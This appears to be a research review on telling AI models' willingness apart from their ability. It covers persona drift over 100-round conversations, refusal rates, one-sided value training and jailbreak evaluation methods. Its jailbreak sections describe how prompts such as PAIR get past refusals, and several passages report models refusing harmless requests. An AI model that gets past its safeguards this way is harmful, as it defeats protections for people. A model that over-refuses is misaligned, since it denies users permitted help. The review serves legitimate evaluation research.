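In a smaller version of the model, consistency with general characters rose from 75.25 to 81.18 over SFT and reinforcement learning, but the score for remembering facts from earlier in the conversation fell from 80.50 to 67.50. Each conversation tested memory only once, so those scores are noisy. Still, a drop that large suggests that a model can get better at sounding like a character while getting worse at remembering what the character has been told.

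## Role-play and instruction following in long conversations

If a model playing a vampire starts to answer like an ordinary chatbot, it may have become less willing to play the part, or it may have lost track of an instruction from 50 messages earlier. Researchers can look for the cause by checking whether the model still follows harmless instructions and how it behaves without a persona. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons in *Persistent Personas?*, using conversations of about 100 rounds (one user message and one reply per round).

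### Testing a character after 100 rounds

The study covers seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the witch Mary Sibley, the spaceship computer HAL 9000 and the pregnant teenager Juno MacGuff. A system prompt described the character and told the model to stay in the role. Each model also went through the same conversations without a persona.

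There were two kinds of conversation. In "persona-directed" dialogues, an interviewer asked the character about topics such as childhood and values. In "goal-oriented" dialogues, the user sent requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut each finished dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from zero rounds to the full length, and added the test question at each point, because holding a new 100-round conversation for every question would have cost too much. The questions are the same at every point, so a change in score reflects the preceding conversation.

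Some questions were about the character's life and expertise. Others were general instructions, such as converting a decimal number to binary. For both kinds, an LLM judge compared the model's answer with a reference answer, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the model won. IFBench tests whether a model follows rules that a program can check, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. The harmful and harmless requests came from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023).

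Luz de Araujo and colleagues published their results as curves, so the ranges in this table are approximate. The ranges cover the averages at all points in the conversations, with and without a persona.

| Measure | Range | With a persona, from first round to last | Compared with no persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, questions about the character | 80–95% | Fell | Not compared |
| Win rate, general instructions | 65–75% | Rose | Lower at first, then similar |
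| IFBench accuracy | 23–27% | Mostly no significant change | Usually lower |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 60–90% | Rose | Lower at first, then equal or higher |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 10–30% | Rose in interviews, fell in task conversations | Higher |

### How the characters faded

The judge also rated every reply in the dialogues from 1 to 5 for knowledge, style and staying in character. In task conversations, the ratings were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered. In interviews, they fell significantly only in the final rounds. Every dialogue fit within the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once), so the character description stayed in the input.

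*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that the model gives the system prompt less weight as the prompt becomes a smaller part of the text.

The models went back to their default behavior rather than becoming incoherent. Luz de Araujo and colleagues searched for word patterns that distinguished answers with a persona from answers without one. For example, "Magnificent" was typical of the boastful hunter Gaston, while "As an AI" was typical of the model with no persona. By the last round, the number of such patterns had fallen by 41%. Answers to personality questions also moved away from the character's traits and toward the model's default traits.

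Reluctance to play villains doesn't explain this drift well. It should have affected the interviews most, since they ask about the character's past and values, but the models lost their characters faster when giving recipes and travel tips. Larger models also stayed in character better. With each step up in size, from the small models to larger models from the same families to Gemini, the win rate on questions about the character dropped about 18 points less. This suggests that the drift comes from limited ability, though Gemini differs from the other models in more than size.

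### Harmless instructions as a baseline

If a model drops its character and also starts to ignore harmless rules, such as a limit of eight sentences, it is having trouble following instructions in general, and the lost character is little evidence of reluctance. If it drops the character but still follows the harmless rules, reluctance remains a possible cause.

The models seem to fit the second case, because they got better at general instructions as their characters faded. But the test instruction was always in the latest message, while the persona was at the beginning. A model could follow every new request and still lose track of an old one. A fairer baseline would put a harmless rule, such as ending every reply with the word "over", next to the persona in the system prompt and compare how fast the two fade. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites a study in which models gradually forgot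 constraints users had set and returned to their default style, so the harmless rule might well fade too.

The score for general instructions is also unreliable. A human rater agreed with the judge on only 58% of a sample of these comparisons, barely more than chance. The judge also had instructions to prefer the more in-character answer when two were similarly accurate, so the score partly measures role-play. On IFBench, which avoids both problems, the scores of models with personas mostly stayed level.

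### The same model without a persona

The score without a persona measures how well the model follows instructions in general. The difference between that score and the score with a persona measures how much worse the model follows instructions while holding the persona.

In an invented example, a model with a persona follows 65% of instructions in the first round of a conversation and 72% in the last, because it has lost the character by then. Without a persona, the same model follows 75% at first and 73% at the end. Its general instruction following therefore fell by 2 points, while the persona lowered the rate by 10 points at first and by only 1 at the end.

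Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that in interview conversations, models with personas improved at following general instructions until they matched the models without personas. In task conversations, the gap on IFBench also closed, but there the models without personas had become worse. A reader who sees only the scores with a persona can't tell these two cases apart.

The second case also shows that the no-persona level can change. *The Assistant Axis* found that a model's default persona drifts in long conversations about philosophy and therapy but stays mostly stable in conversations about coding. Each score therefore needs a no-persona comparison from a conversation of the same length and kind, which this study provides.

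An unobjectionable persona can still make a model follow instructions less reliably. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same tasks with and without a phrase like "as a data scientist". With the persona, the share of answers that met every checkable rule fell by 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4 and 30 for Llama 3.3. Models have no obvious reason to resist playing a data scientist, so reluctance is an unlikely cause.

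Personas reduced instruction following much more here than on IFBench in the longer study, although these conversations lasted only three to five turns. This may be because IFBench is so hard that accuracy was about 25% even without a persona, which left little room for it to fall.

### More refusals and fewer refusals at once

At the start of a conversation, models with personas refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones than the same models without personas. Personas can therefore appear to make models either more or less willing to answer, depending on which kind of request is tested. Averaging the refusal rates for the two kinds can hide the change entirely.

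In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones without a persona, and 65% and 25% with one. If the test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the model refuses 45% of requests in both conditions. In signal detection terms, its sensitivity to the difference between harmful and harmless requests has halved, from a d′ of 2.1 to 1.1, while its overall readiness to refuse has barely changed.

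Over the conversations, refusals of harmful requests rose from about 60% to about 90%, reaching or passing the level without a persona. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first answered a question about how to kill someone painfully but refused after 102 rounds of interview.

As task conversations went on, the models' refusals of harmless requests fell toward the no-persona level, so the models became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In interviews, the models came to refuse more requests of both kinds, and refusals of harmless ones rose further above the no-persona level. At the start, for example, Gemma playing Mary Sibley would explain how to stage a massacre for a TV show, but after an interview it refused.

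A lower refusal rate for harmful requests doesn't always mean more harmful help. When a user asked a model playing Michael Scott, the manager from *The Office*, how to "snipe" a local politician, it took the word to mean exposing the politician's failings. Under the judge's instructions, any attempt to address the question counts as an answer, however far it strays, so this reply lowers the refusal rate without giving any dangerous advice.

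The no-persona run matters here too, because some models refuse harmless tasks whatever persona they are given. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to take on identities such as a Black person or a Muslim and rate how offensive texts were. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time with a persona, only 12 percentage points more than without one. Qwen1.5 32B refused 17% of the time with a persona and never without one, so the persona made more difference to Qwen even though Llama 2 refused far more often.

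### Refusing harmless requests in character

XSTest has 25 harmless questions about public figures or places, such as Queen Elizabeth II's date of birth, and 25 about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. The answers can't hurt anyone, so a model that refuses may be reacting to words like "home address" without considering whose address it is. Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-4 complied with nearly all of the harmless questions in their test but fully refused 52% of those about fictional characters.

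A refusal can also be quite good role-play. When Gemini was playing Juno and was asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, it declined, saying it was "not some Disney character's personal assistant". Without a persona, after the same interview questions, it explained that Minnie lives in a fictional world and is often shown in places like Mickey's Toontown. So the model was able to give a harmless answer, and the persona changed whether it did.

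HAL 9000's profile includes the catchphrase "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." Models playing HAL refused up to about 60% of harmless requests, roughly twice the highest rate for any other character. They also refused most harmful requests from the start, while models playing Lestat and Mary Sibley at first refused fewer than half. Some of these differences probably reflect how well the models played their parts. If a later checkpoint refused more often as HAL, it might have become more cautious or better at playing HAL.

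*RoleMRC* (2025), a benchmark that combines role-play with instruction following, similarly includes questions that a character should refuse because the answer is beyond that character's abilities. Sorting refusals by their stated reason would help distinguish a model playing a medieval queen who doesn't know what Python is from a model that says it is an AI and can't help. The refusal rate in *Persistent Personas?* includes both kinds, since its judge counted any explicit statement of unwillingness or inability.

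### Skills that role-play and instruction following share

Staying in character is partly a matter of following instructions, so subtracting a model's instruction-following score from its role-play score does not isolate willingness. If a stage of training makes a model better at keeping track of its prompt, both scores might rise by 10 points. The difference between them would then stay the same, even though the model had become better at role-play.

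The subtraction can also miss skills that only role-play needs. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) argues that obeying an explicit command differs fundamentally from acting on a persona that a profile only implies. A model given a description of a proud, lonely queen has to work out how she would answer a request for a shortbread recipe, whereas a rule about conjunctions states exactly what to do.

Role-play and instruction-following scores can move in opposite directions. In Ji and colleagues' study, adding a persona made answers more expert in seven of the eight models but made all eight worse at following rules. Subtracting the instruction-following score from the role-play score would therefore count broken rules as extra success at playing the expert. Reporting the scores side by side is safer, with the instruction-following score used only to judge whether a model's failure to stay in character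 could be part of a wider failure to follow instructions.

### From finished models to checkpoints

All seven models in *Persistent Personas?* had finished post-training, so the study has no results for base models or for successive checkpoints of one model. The same method would work on checkpoints if each one had its own run without a persona, but comparisons would be harder to interpret because each model continues from its own earlier replies. If a checkpoint slips out of character in round 5, the slip stays in the conversation and may encourage more, so a large difference between two checkpoints at round 100 could have started with one early mistake. Researchers could avoid this by giving every checkpoint the same 100 rounds of in-character replies, though they would then need a separate test of how soon each checkpoint slips when it writes the replies itself.

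## Models trained toward one side of a harmless disagreement

A model that generally follows instructions well may still fail to take a particular side when told to. It might be unable to identify that side's answer, or it might be able to and still give a different one. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) calls these "can't" and "won't" failures. To separate them, the researchers trained models to favor one side of everyday disagreements, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible, then told them to take the other side. They also checked whether the models could identify the other side's answer.

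Both sides of these disagreements are reasonable, so ordinary safety training does little to make a model resist either one. The researchers also did the one-sided training themselves, so they knew what had changed between checkpoints.

### Six disagreements, twelve runs

The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. The questions cover six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures:

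- deferring to authority or questioning it
- putting the individual first or the group
- seeking predictability or accepting uncertainty
- valuing competition and success or care and quality of life
- working toward future rewards or honoring traditions and present needs
- enjoying life freely or showing restraint

For each dimension, Dierking and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model toward each side, which made twelve runs per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. Each copy was given questions with both actions and learned to reply with the action on its assigned side.

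The researchers also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on Llama-3.1. In RLHF, a second model learns from examples which answers people prefer, and the first model is rewarded for answers that the second scores highly. Here the researchers set the preferences themselves by marking the chosen side's action as better.

They saved checkpoints throughout the runs and held out 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work or family. Testing a model on office questions after it had learned to favor planning in travel questions, for example, showed whether the preference had spread to new topics.

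### Default choice, following and recognition

Each checkpoint answered the same questions under three kinds of prompt.

The default prompt doesn't mention a side. The score is the share of questions on which the model prefers the action it was trained toward.

The steering prompt describes one side as a principle and tells the model that it "MUST follow the decision principle without exception". The researchers gave this instruction once for each side. The model counts as following the instruction on a question only if it prefers the matching action both times.

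The recognition prompt gives the same principle but asks which action fits it better, and adds that the question is not about the model's own preference. Again, a question counts as recognized only if the model answers correctly for both sides.

The researchers labeled the two actions A and B and compared the probabilities the model gave each letter. Models sometimes give one letter a higher probability regardless of what it stands for, so the researchers presented the actions in both orders and averaged the results.

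Suppose training has taught a model to plan trips in detail. The table shows invented probabilities for the flexible action, and the remaining probability goes to the planned action.

| Prompt | Flexible action is A | Flexible action is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the flexible side | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Which action fits flexibility? | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

This model leans toward the letter B. It would seem to fail at recognition in the first order alone, but it passes because its average of 0.65 is above one half. When told to take the flexible side, it still prefers to plan. If it also gets both prompts about planning right, the model recognizes the question but does not follow it, which is a "won't" failure. If the average in the second row were 0.30, the model would neither recognize nor follow, which is a "can't" failure.

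A "won't" failure in this test means that the model identified the right action and then chose the other one. It is not an open refusal, because the score only compares two letters.

### Default collapse and loss of steerability

Dierking and colleagues use "default collapse" to mean that a model's answers concentrate on one side when the prompt doesn't name one. A model that has lost steerability also stops taking the other side when told to.

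SFT reduced both the share of questions Llama followed, from 88% to 0.9%, and the share it recognized, from 76% to 11%. Its default score rose from 50% to 100%, having started at 50% because each dimension had one run toward each side. The results were nearly the same for work and family, the topics left out of training.

Following and recognition fell at similar rates in most of the experiments, and models failed to recognize most of the questions they failed to follow. The totals for the final Llama checkpoints imply that about 10% of questions were recognized but not followed, and 88–89% were neither. Dierking and colleagues conclude that refusing to follow the instruction accounts for only a small share of the lost steerability.

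The DPO runs show that default collapse can happen without much loss of steerability. When DPO was set to hold GPT-4.1 mini most tightly to its starting point, the model chose the trained side almost every time by default, yet it still followed and recognized more than 80% of questions. At the loosest setting, both scores fell below 25%. A checkpoint that sounds kind in every ordinary conversation may therefore still be able and willing to play someone cruel, so its default behavior is poor evidence of whether it can or will.

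The RLHF results are harder to interpret. The default score rose from 52% under the tightest setting to 92% under the loosest, but many of these checkpoints gave the letters A and B less than 40% of the total probability, so the comparison ignored most of what they might have written. Some SFT checkpoints had this problem too, but it doesn't explain their loss of steerability. The six Llama runs that kept at least 80% of the probability on the two letters were steerable on at most 0.9% of questions.

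### A recognition score below chance

Llama's final recognition score of 11% is low enough to raise doubts about what the test measured. A model that guessed would be right about each side half the time and about both sides a quarter of the time, so it would score 25%. A model that ignored the principle and always chose the same action would score 0%, which is closer to Llama's score.

One would expect this from its training, because SFT had taught it to choose one side's action whenever it saw a situation followed by two actions, and the recognition prompt has the same form. The model may still have encoded which action was flexible but given the trained answer anyway. The test would then wrongly record a "can't" failure.

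Scoring the two sides separately would help check this, because a model with such a habit would be right about the trained side nearly every time and wrong about the other. Another option is to show the model one action and ask which of two principles the action expresses, so that neither choice is an answer the model has learned to give.

The free-form results also suggest that the models kept more of their ability to tell the two sides apart than the recognition score implies. Dierking and colleagues removed the two actions and had Llama answer in its own words. An LLM judge rated each answer on a seven-point scale, where 7 is full agreement with the requested side and 4 is neutral. The starting model averaged 6.28. After 1,314 training updates, the average was 4.89 when the prompt asked for the side opposed to training, so the answers still leaned toward the requested side. The same checkpoints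 followed the prompt on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions. A model that couldn't tell which action was flexible would be unlikely to argue for flexibility, even weakly.

Free-form steerability declined when measured by where the instructed answers ended up, but not when measured by how far the instruction moved them. Answers at that point averaged 1.89 on the scale for the opposing side without an instruction and 4.89 with one, a shift of 3.00 points. Before training, the instruction had moved them from 4.00 to 6.28, a shift of 2.28 points. The shift was larger after training partly because there was more room to move. For role-play, the final position matters more, since a model that ends up almost neutral plays a villain poorly however far the prompt has moved it.

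With RLHF, the free-form results contradict the multiple-choice ones. Looser settings made the multiple-choice scores fall faster, but the free-form average ended higher under the loosest setting (5.38) than under one of the tightest (4.31). The judge rejected about a third of the answers in both cases, so neither figure is very reliable.

### Repairing the models with recognition questions

Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama checkpoints from SFT on recognition questions alone. The questions used the situations from the original training, with principles from both sides, and never told the model to take a side. After a few updates, following and recognition both rose from near zero to over 90% on the held-out questions, and they ended at 95% and 94%, respectively.

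The default score mostly stayed at 90%, where SFT had put it, but it fell to 35% in the run trained toward traditions and present needs. Free-form steerability rose to 6.63, above its starting level, though the average leaves out the 13% of answers the judge rejected.

The joint recovery suggests that recognition and following are closely linked. Dierking and colleagues don't take it as proof that losing one caused the loss of the other, because the two kinds of prompt are worded alike and training on one might improve the other directly.

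In half of the repair examples, the right answer was the action that SFT had trained the model not to choose. The repair therefore gave the model practice in choosing that action when a principle called for it, which is also what the steering prompt requires. This practice would help equally whether the model had lost the ability to recognize the other side or had only stopped using the principle.

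A second experiment used survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagree. The political pair was very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, and the religious pair was atheists and Protestants. The table compares the results with those for cultural values.

| Questions | Score | Start | After SFT | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural values | Followed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
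| Cultural values | Recognized | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Politics | Followed | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Politics | Recognized | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| Religion | Followed | 42% | 32% | 78% |
| Religion | Recognized | 14% | 19% | 78% |

In politics, recognition rose during SFT while following fell, so the two don't always decline together. The religion scores moved the same way, but they come from only 50 held-out questions.

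The starting scores are a bigger problem for the test. Before any one-sided training, the model followed 46% of the political questions but recognized only 13%, so it must have followed at least 33% without recognizing them. For cultural values, the figure is at least 12%. This should almost never happen if following depended on recognition, so the recognition prompt must sometimes miss knowledge the model can use. Failing a recognition question is therefore weaker evidence of inability than passing one is of unwillingness.

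### Fast recovery as evidence of retained ability

The speed of the repair is another reason to think the models had kept the skill. A few updates might be enough to restore access to it, but probably could not have rebuilt it if SFT had destroyed it.

Researchers often use this reasoning to test unlearning, training meant to make a model forget something. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) describes an attack that recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after every method tested, as long as the unlearning had left the model's other abilities intact, so the information had been hidden rather than removed. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), models that seemed to have lost mathematical ability regained it after training on format alone, which could hardly have taught them mathematics.

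A possible explanation is that fine-tuning disables a route that many memories share. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) suggests that relearning a few items reopens this route, which brings back other items that weren't in the retraining data. Something similar could explain why Llama improved on work and family questions after a repair that included no such questions.

But we can call a recovery fast only by comparing it with something, and the repair experiment has no such comparison. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) made one in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small networks on an artificial language with four levels of grammar rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the rules. The networks soon almost stopped using the deleted rules, but their activations continued to represent deleted and kept rules with the same meaning similarly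 until fine-tuning had gone on for orders of magnitude longer.

Luo and colleagues then retrained one of these networks on the full language and measured how long the deleted rules took to return. For three of the four levels, the rules returned faster than a new network learned them, provided that retraining began before the activations had changed. After very long fine-tuning, most of this advantage was gone.

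At the lowest level, however, the fine-tuned network always took longer to relearn the rules than a new network took to learn them, even while its activations still represented them well. These rules were easy to learn from scratch, whereas retraining first had to undo the suppression. Slow recovery therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost what it learned.

The same two stages appeared in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It largely stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps. The model recovered French immediately if French text returned to the training data early enough, but relearned it much less well if the text returned later.

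For Llama, the obvious comparison would be to give the repair to the starting model, before any one-sided training. On the political questions, the repair raised recognition to 64%, far above the original 13%, so it must have taught the model something about the task as well as restoring what SFT had taken away. If the starting model improved just as quickly, the speed of the repair would be weak evidence of retained ability.

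Even so, blocked access seems the more likely explanation for the cultural-value results. The best evidence comes from before the repair, when the models could still argue for a side even though they almost never chose its actions.

### Applying the test to villains

The recognition test is easy to adapt to role-play. Researchers could give each checkpoint a poisoner's profile and ask which of two lines suits the character better, then ask about the same two lines with a kind character's profile. This could help explain results such as Jun and colleagues' finding that fidelity in immoral scenes fell from 13.44 to 7.01 after DPO. If the checkpoint trained with DPO recognized villains' lines as well as the earlier one did, a loss of understanding probably didn't cause the drop.

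It would be harder to conclude that the checkpoint was unwilling, because a model might know that a quiet threat suits a poisoner better than an insult and still be unable to write a good threat.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to ordinary post-training, which combines many aims. Dierking and colleagues trained each model on a single disagreement, always toward the same side. Finished models can take sides when told to. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), models gave neutral answers to 37.93% of political questions by default, but to only 1.92% under one of the prompts that assigned a position. However, *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models have trouble adapting to information in a prompt. A different tuning method mostly kept this ability at the level of the base models, so post-training need not reduce it.

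Refusal training also differs from training toward one of two answers because it teaches a model to decline a type of request. If the character is a torturer, the model might decline the recognition question too. Comparing the probabilities of A and B would hide this, because one letter will be more likely than the other even if the model would almost certainly have refused. Researchers should therefore report the combined probability of the two letters.

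An open refusal doesn't prove a "won't" failure either. In *When Models Refuse*, Kabir (2025) told two models of similar size to answer political questions as a liberal or a conservative. Gemma 2 9B played both, while Llama 3.1 8B often refused to answer as a conservative. Using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into separate features, Kabir found that each political statement activated about seven times as many features in Gemma as in Llama.

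That comparison is weak because each model had its own autoencoder and Llama's was made for the base version. A second experiment avoids this problem by changing only Gemma. Gemma refused more often when Kabir switched off a small set of its political features. At least some refusals of harmless roles may therefore happen because the model lacks usable knowledge about the role.

The models in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) adopted some political positions less readily than others, and a check of their answers found little sign of safety refusals. The experiment couldn't show whether the training data contained too few examples of those positions or post-training had altered them. A recognition test would have been useful.

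Researchers could also try the repair on villains by training a checkpoint to pick out their lines and then having it write scenes. Picking lines gives almost no practice in writing them, so if the scenes improved quickly, the checkpoint probably already had most of the writing skill. But the training would also reward the checkpoint for choosing cruel lines, which could make it more willing to write them as well as better at recognizing them.

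## Models without refusals, and refusals added to harmless tasks

Training a checkpoint to pick out a villain's lines could change both its ability and its willingness. To measure ability alone, researchers need a test in which willingness stays the same. They have built several while studying jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get past a model's refusals. Some tests use a model that doesn't refuse, or questions that no model has reason to refuse. Others start with a harmless subject, such as mathematics, and make a model refuse it, so researchers already know how well the model does when it doesn't refuse.

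### Scoring the answer as well as the refusal

A jailbreak published in 2023 had a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the result, GPT-4 did answer, but too vaguely or incoherently to help anyone. They therefore designed a score that also depends on the quality of the answer:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2.

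An LLM judge sets "refused" to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. It also rates the answer from 1 to 5 on how specific and how convincing it is. An answer that isn't a refusal scores the average of these two ratings after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so ratings of 4 for specific and 3 for convincing give (0.75 + 0.50)/2 = 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both. Like the product of engagement and quality, this score mixes willingness with ability.

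Even the "refused" part of the score can reflect a lack of ability as well as unwillingness. The judge is instructed to count an answer as a refusal if it contains nothing relevant to the request or nothing specific enough to help, so a base model that replied to a request with a list of other requests would count as refusing. Researchers who adapt the score to role-play should put incoherent answers in a separate category.

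Souly and colleagues compared several ways of judging jailbreaks with the ratings of five people, who labeled 1,361 answers by how much each would help someone with a harmful aim.

| Way of judging | Average overestimate, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Agreement with people's ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for refusal phrases | 0.484 | −0.39 |
| Asking a language model whether the answer is a refusal | 0.354 | −0.29 |
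| StrongREJECT score | 0.012 | 0.85 |

In the last column, 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. Both methods that looked only for refusals greatly overstated success and tended to rank the jailbreaks backwards. Better refusal detection would not have solved the problem, since the second method already used a language model instead of a list of phrases, and many answers were neither refusals nor useful.

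### Phrase matching and repeated tries in 2026

Two years later, jailbreak success rates still depended heavily on how researchers scored the answers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight jailbreaks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. One jailbreak ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when scored by a search for refusal phrases, but last, with 2.7%, when scored by a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. The researchers read 50 of the answers this jailbreak drew from one model and found that 31 just restated the request.

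The number of tries matters too. If a model complies on a share p of its tries, and the tries are independent, the chance that it complies at least once in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Suppose a checkpoint plays a certain villain on 20% of tries. In five tries, it has a 67% chance of playing him at least once. If researchers count one success in any number of tries as a pass, a checkpoint given five tries will look more than three times as willing as an identical checkpoint given one.

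Nguyen and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind without any jailbreak. Llama 2 7B used a refusal phrase in response to all 50 requests when asked once, but when asked 100 times, it answered every request at least once without such a phrase. The language-model judge found a harmful answer for only half of the requests, and a person who read the answers informally found one for 42%. Some of the other answers were incoherent.

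The researchers recommend defining success exactly, allowing the same number of tries in every condition, including the unaltered request, and checking the judge against human labels. Their own study only partly meets the last recommendation. They rechecked the cases that the judge had counted as successes and mostly agreed with it, but they had no independent labels. The models were also small and, in two cases, old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current models. The recommendations still apply just as well to comparisons of role-play.

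### Altered prompts where refusal should not matter

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less able as well as more willing. An ordinary model's score on harmful requests reflects both ability and willingness, so they ran two experiments to isolate ability.

The first used Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral that its developers had trained to answer requests other models refuse. Souly and colleagues altered 313 harmful requests in 37 ways and scored Dolphin's answers. They reasoned that since Dolphin was already willing to answer, any change in its score had to be a change in ability. Most of the alterations lowered its score substantially.

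The second experiment in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024) gave an ordinary model, GPT-4o, 171 multiple-choice questions it had no reason to refuse. The questions came from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and were altered in the same 37 ways. GPT-4o got 75% right without alterations. Nearly all of the alterations lowered its accuracy, and one family of them lowered it to below 15%.

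MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. GPT-4o must therefore often have given no readable choice, rather than a wrong one. An earlier version of the study, by Souly and colleagues, left out answers that didn't pick a valid option. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 78% to 35% under some alterations, so the prompts also made the model choose worse.

In both experiments, the alterations that most often got past refusals in ordinary models also tended to lower quality the most. Bowen and colleagues call this the "willingness-capabilities tradeoff". The evidence for this tradeoff is weaker than the evidence that jailbreaks reduce ability, because the researchers measured how often jailbreaks got past refusals by searching for refusal phrases, the least accurate method in their own comparison. A prompt that makes every model write nonsense will produce few refusal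 phrases and poor answers, so it will seem to trade ability for willingness even if it makes no model more willing.

### Teaching models to refuse mathematics

Another limitation of the StrongREJECT judge is that it rates whether an answer is convincing, not whether it is right. Few researchers can check the answer to a harmful request, and researchers often have no version of the model without refusals to compare against. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers. They used about 1,000 grade-school math problems, harder competition problems, and 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions.

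The researchers produced the refusals in three ways. They instructed some models not to answer questions on the subject, and fine-tuned others on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safety training and reworded math problems to mention things like bombs, while keeping the numbers the same. As a control, they also wrote versions that mentioned things like unicorns, to separate the effect of a harmful topic from the effect of a strange one.

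The researchers then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and calculated the jailbreak tax:

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after)/accuracy before.

Accuracy "before" is measured before the model learned to refuse, and accuracy "after" counts only the questions it answered once jailbroken. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, originally solved 93.9% of the grade-school problems. If it solved about half that share, 47%, of the problems it answered under a jailbreak, the tax would be about 50%.

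The tax ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%. On the grade-school problems, the most damaging jailbreak was an automated method called PAIR. Its tax of 91% would leave Llama solving only about 8% of the problems it answered. The largest tax for Claude was 26%.

Two checks suggest that refusal training itself did not damage the models. A smaller Llama model that had learned to refuse math scored 84.6% on humanities and social science questions, about the same as the 83.6% it scored before. This shows only that its other abilities survived. Directly reversing the refusals restored most or all of the accuracy on the refused subject, which is better evidence because the models must still have had that ability.

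The tax also has a selection problem, because it compares the model's original accuracy on all the questions with its later accuracy on only the ones it answered. Suppose a model originally solved 90% of all problems and 98% of the easier half. After refusal training and a jailbreak, it answers only the easier half and solves 88% of those. The formula gives a tax of about 2%, but the loss on the problems it answered is about 10%. Several of the jailbreaks got answers to fewer than half of the questions, so this could matter. The researchers have the model's original answers, so they could easily fix this by comparing accuracy before and after on the same questions.

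A jailbreak may also garble the question. Nikolić and colleagues instructed the automated methods to change only the context around each problem, but they could still have lost some information. In that case, part of the jailbreak tax would come from damage to the question rather than to the model's ability to answer it.

PAIR's 91% jailbreak tax is surprising because PAIR was one of the most effective jailbreaks by StrongREJECT scores. The two studies used different requests and models, but the most likely reason for the discrepancy is that a wrong solution can be specific and convincing. A role-play judge could make a similar mistake by rewarding a fluent speech that contradicts the character's profile.

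The tradeoff between willingness and ability also looks less general in this study. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how much it reduced accuracy. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the answer was in the right format, which would exclude most nonsense. This supports the suspicion that phrase matching produced part of the earlier pattern.

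### Whether stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights lost similar shares of their accuracy under most jailbreaks. Harder math problems did not consistently increase the loss.

The results differ for newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on harmless biology questions altered by 28 jailbreaks. Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. The study covers only one family of models, but it is better evidence about recent models than the Llama results are.

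Most of these jailbreaks disguised the question, and the weaker models often couldn't work out what was being asked. That may be why the loss shrank as models improved. Jailbreaks that didn't disguise the question, including those based on role-play, caused only single-digit losses in every model above Haiku.

If an elaborate prompt reduces an early checkpoint's accuracy by a third and a later one's by a twelfth, the later checkpoint will seem to have improved more than it has. Giving both checkpoints the same prompt does not prevent this, so researchers would also have to measure how much the prompt reduces each one's accuracy on a harmless task.

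The losses also varied by task. Across the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues tried some of the jailbreaks on a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training, and its performance on a task with many steps fell by 40% on average. Keeping a schemer's plans consistent through a long scene may be more like that task than like a multiple-choice test, so the small losses on single questions could understate the losses in role-play, though no one has measured this directly.

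### The cost of a persona prompt

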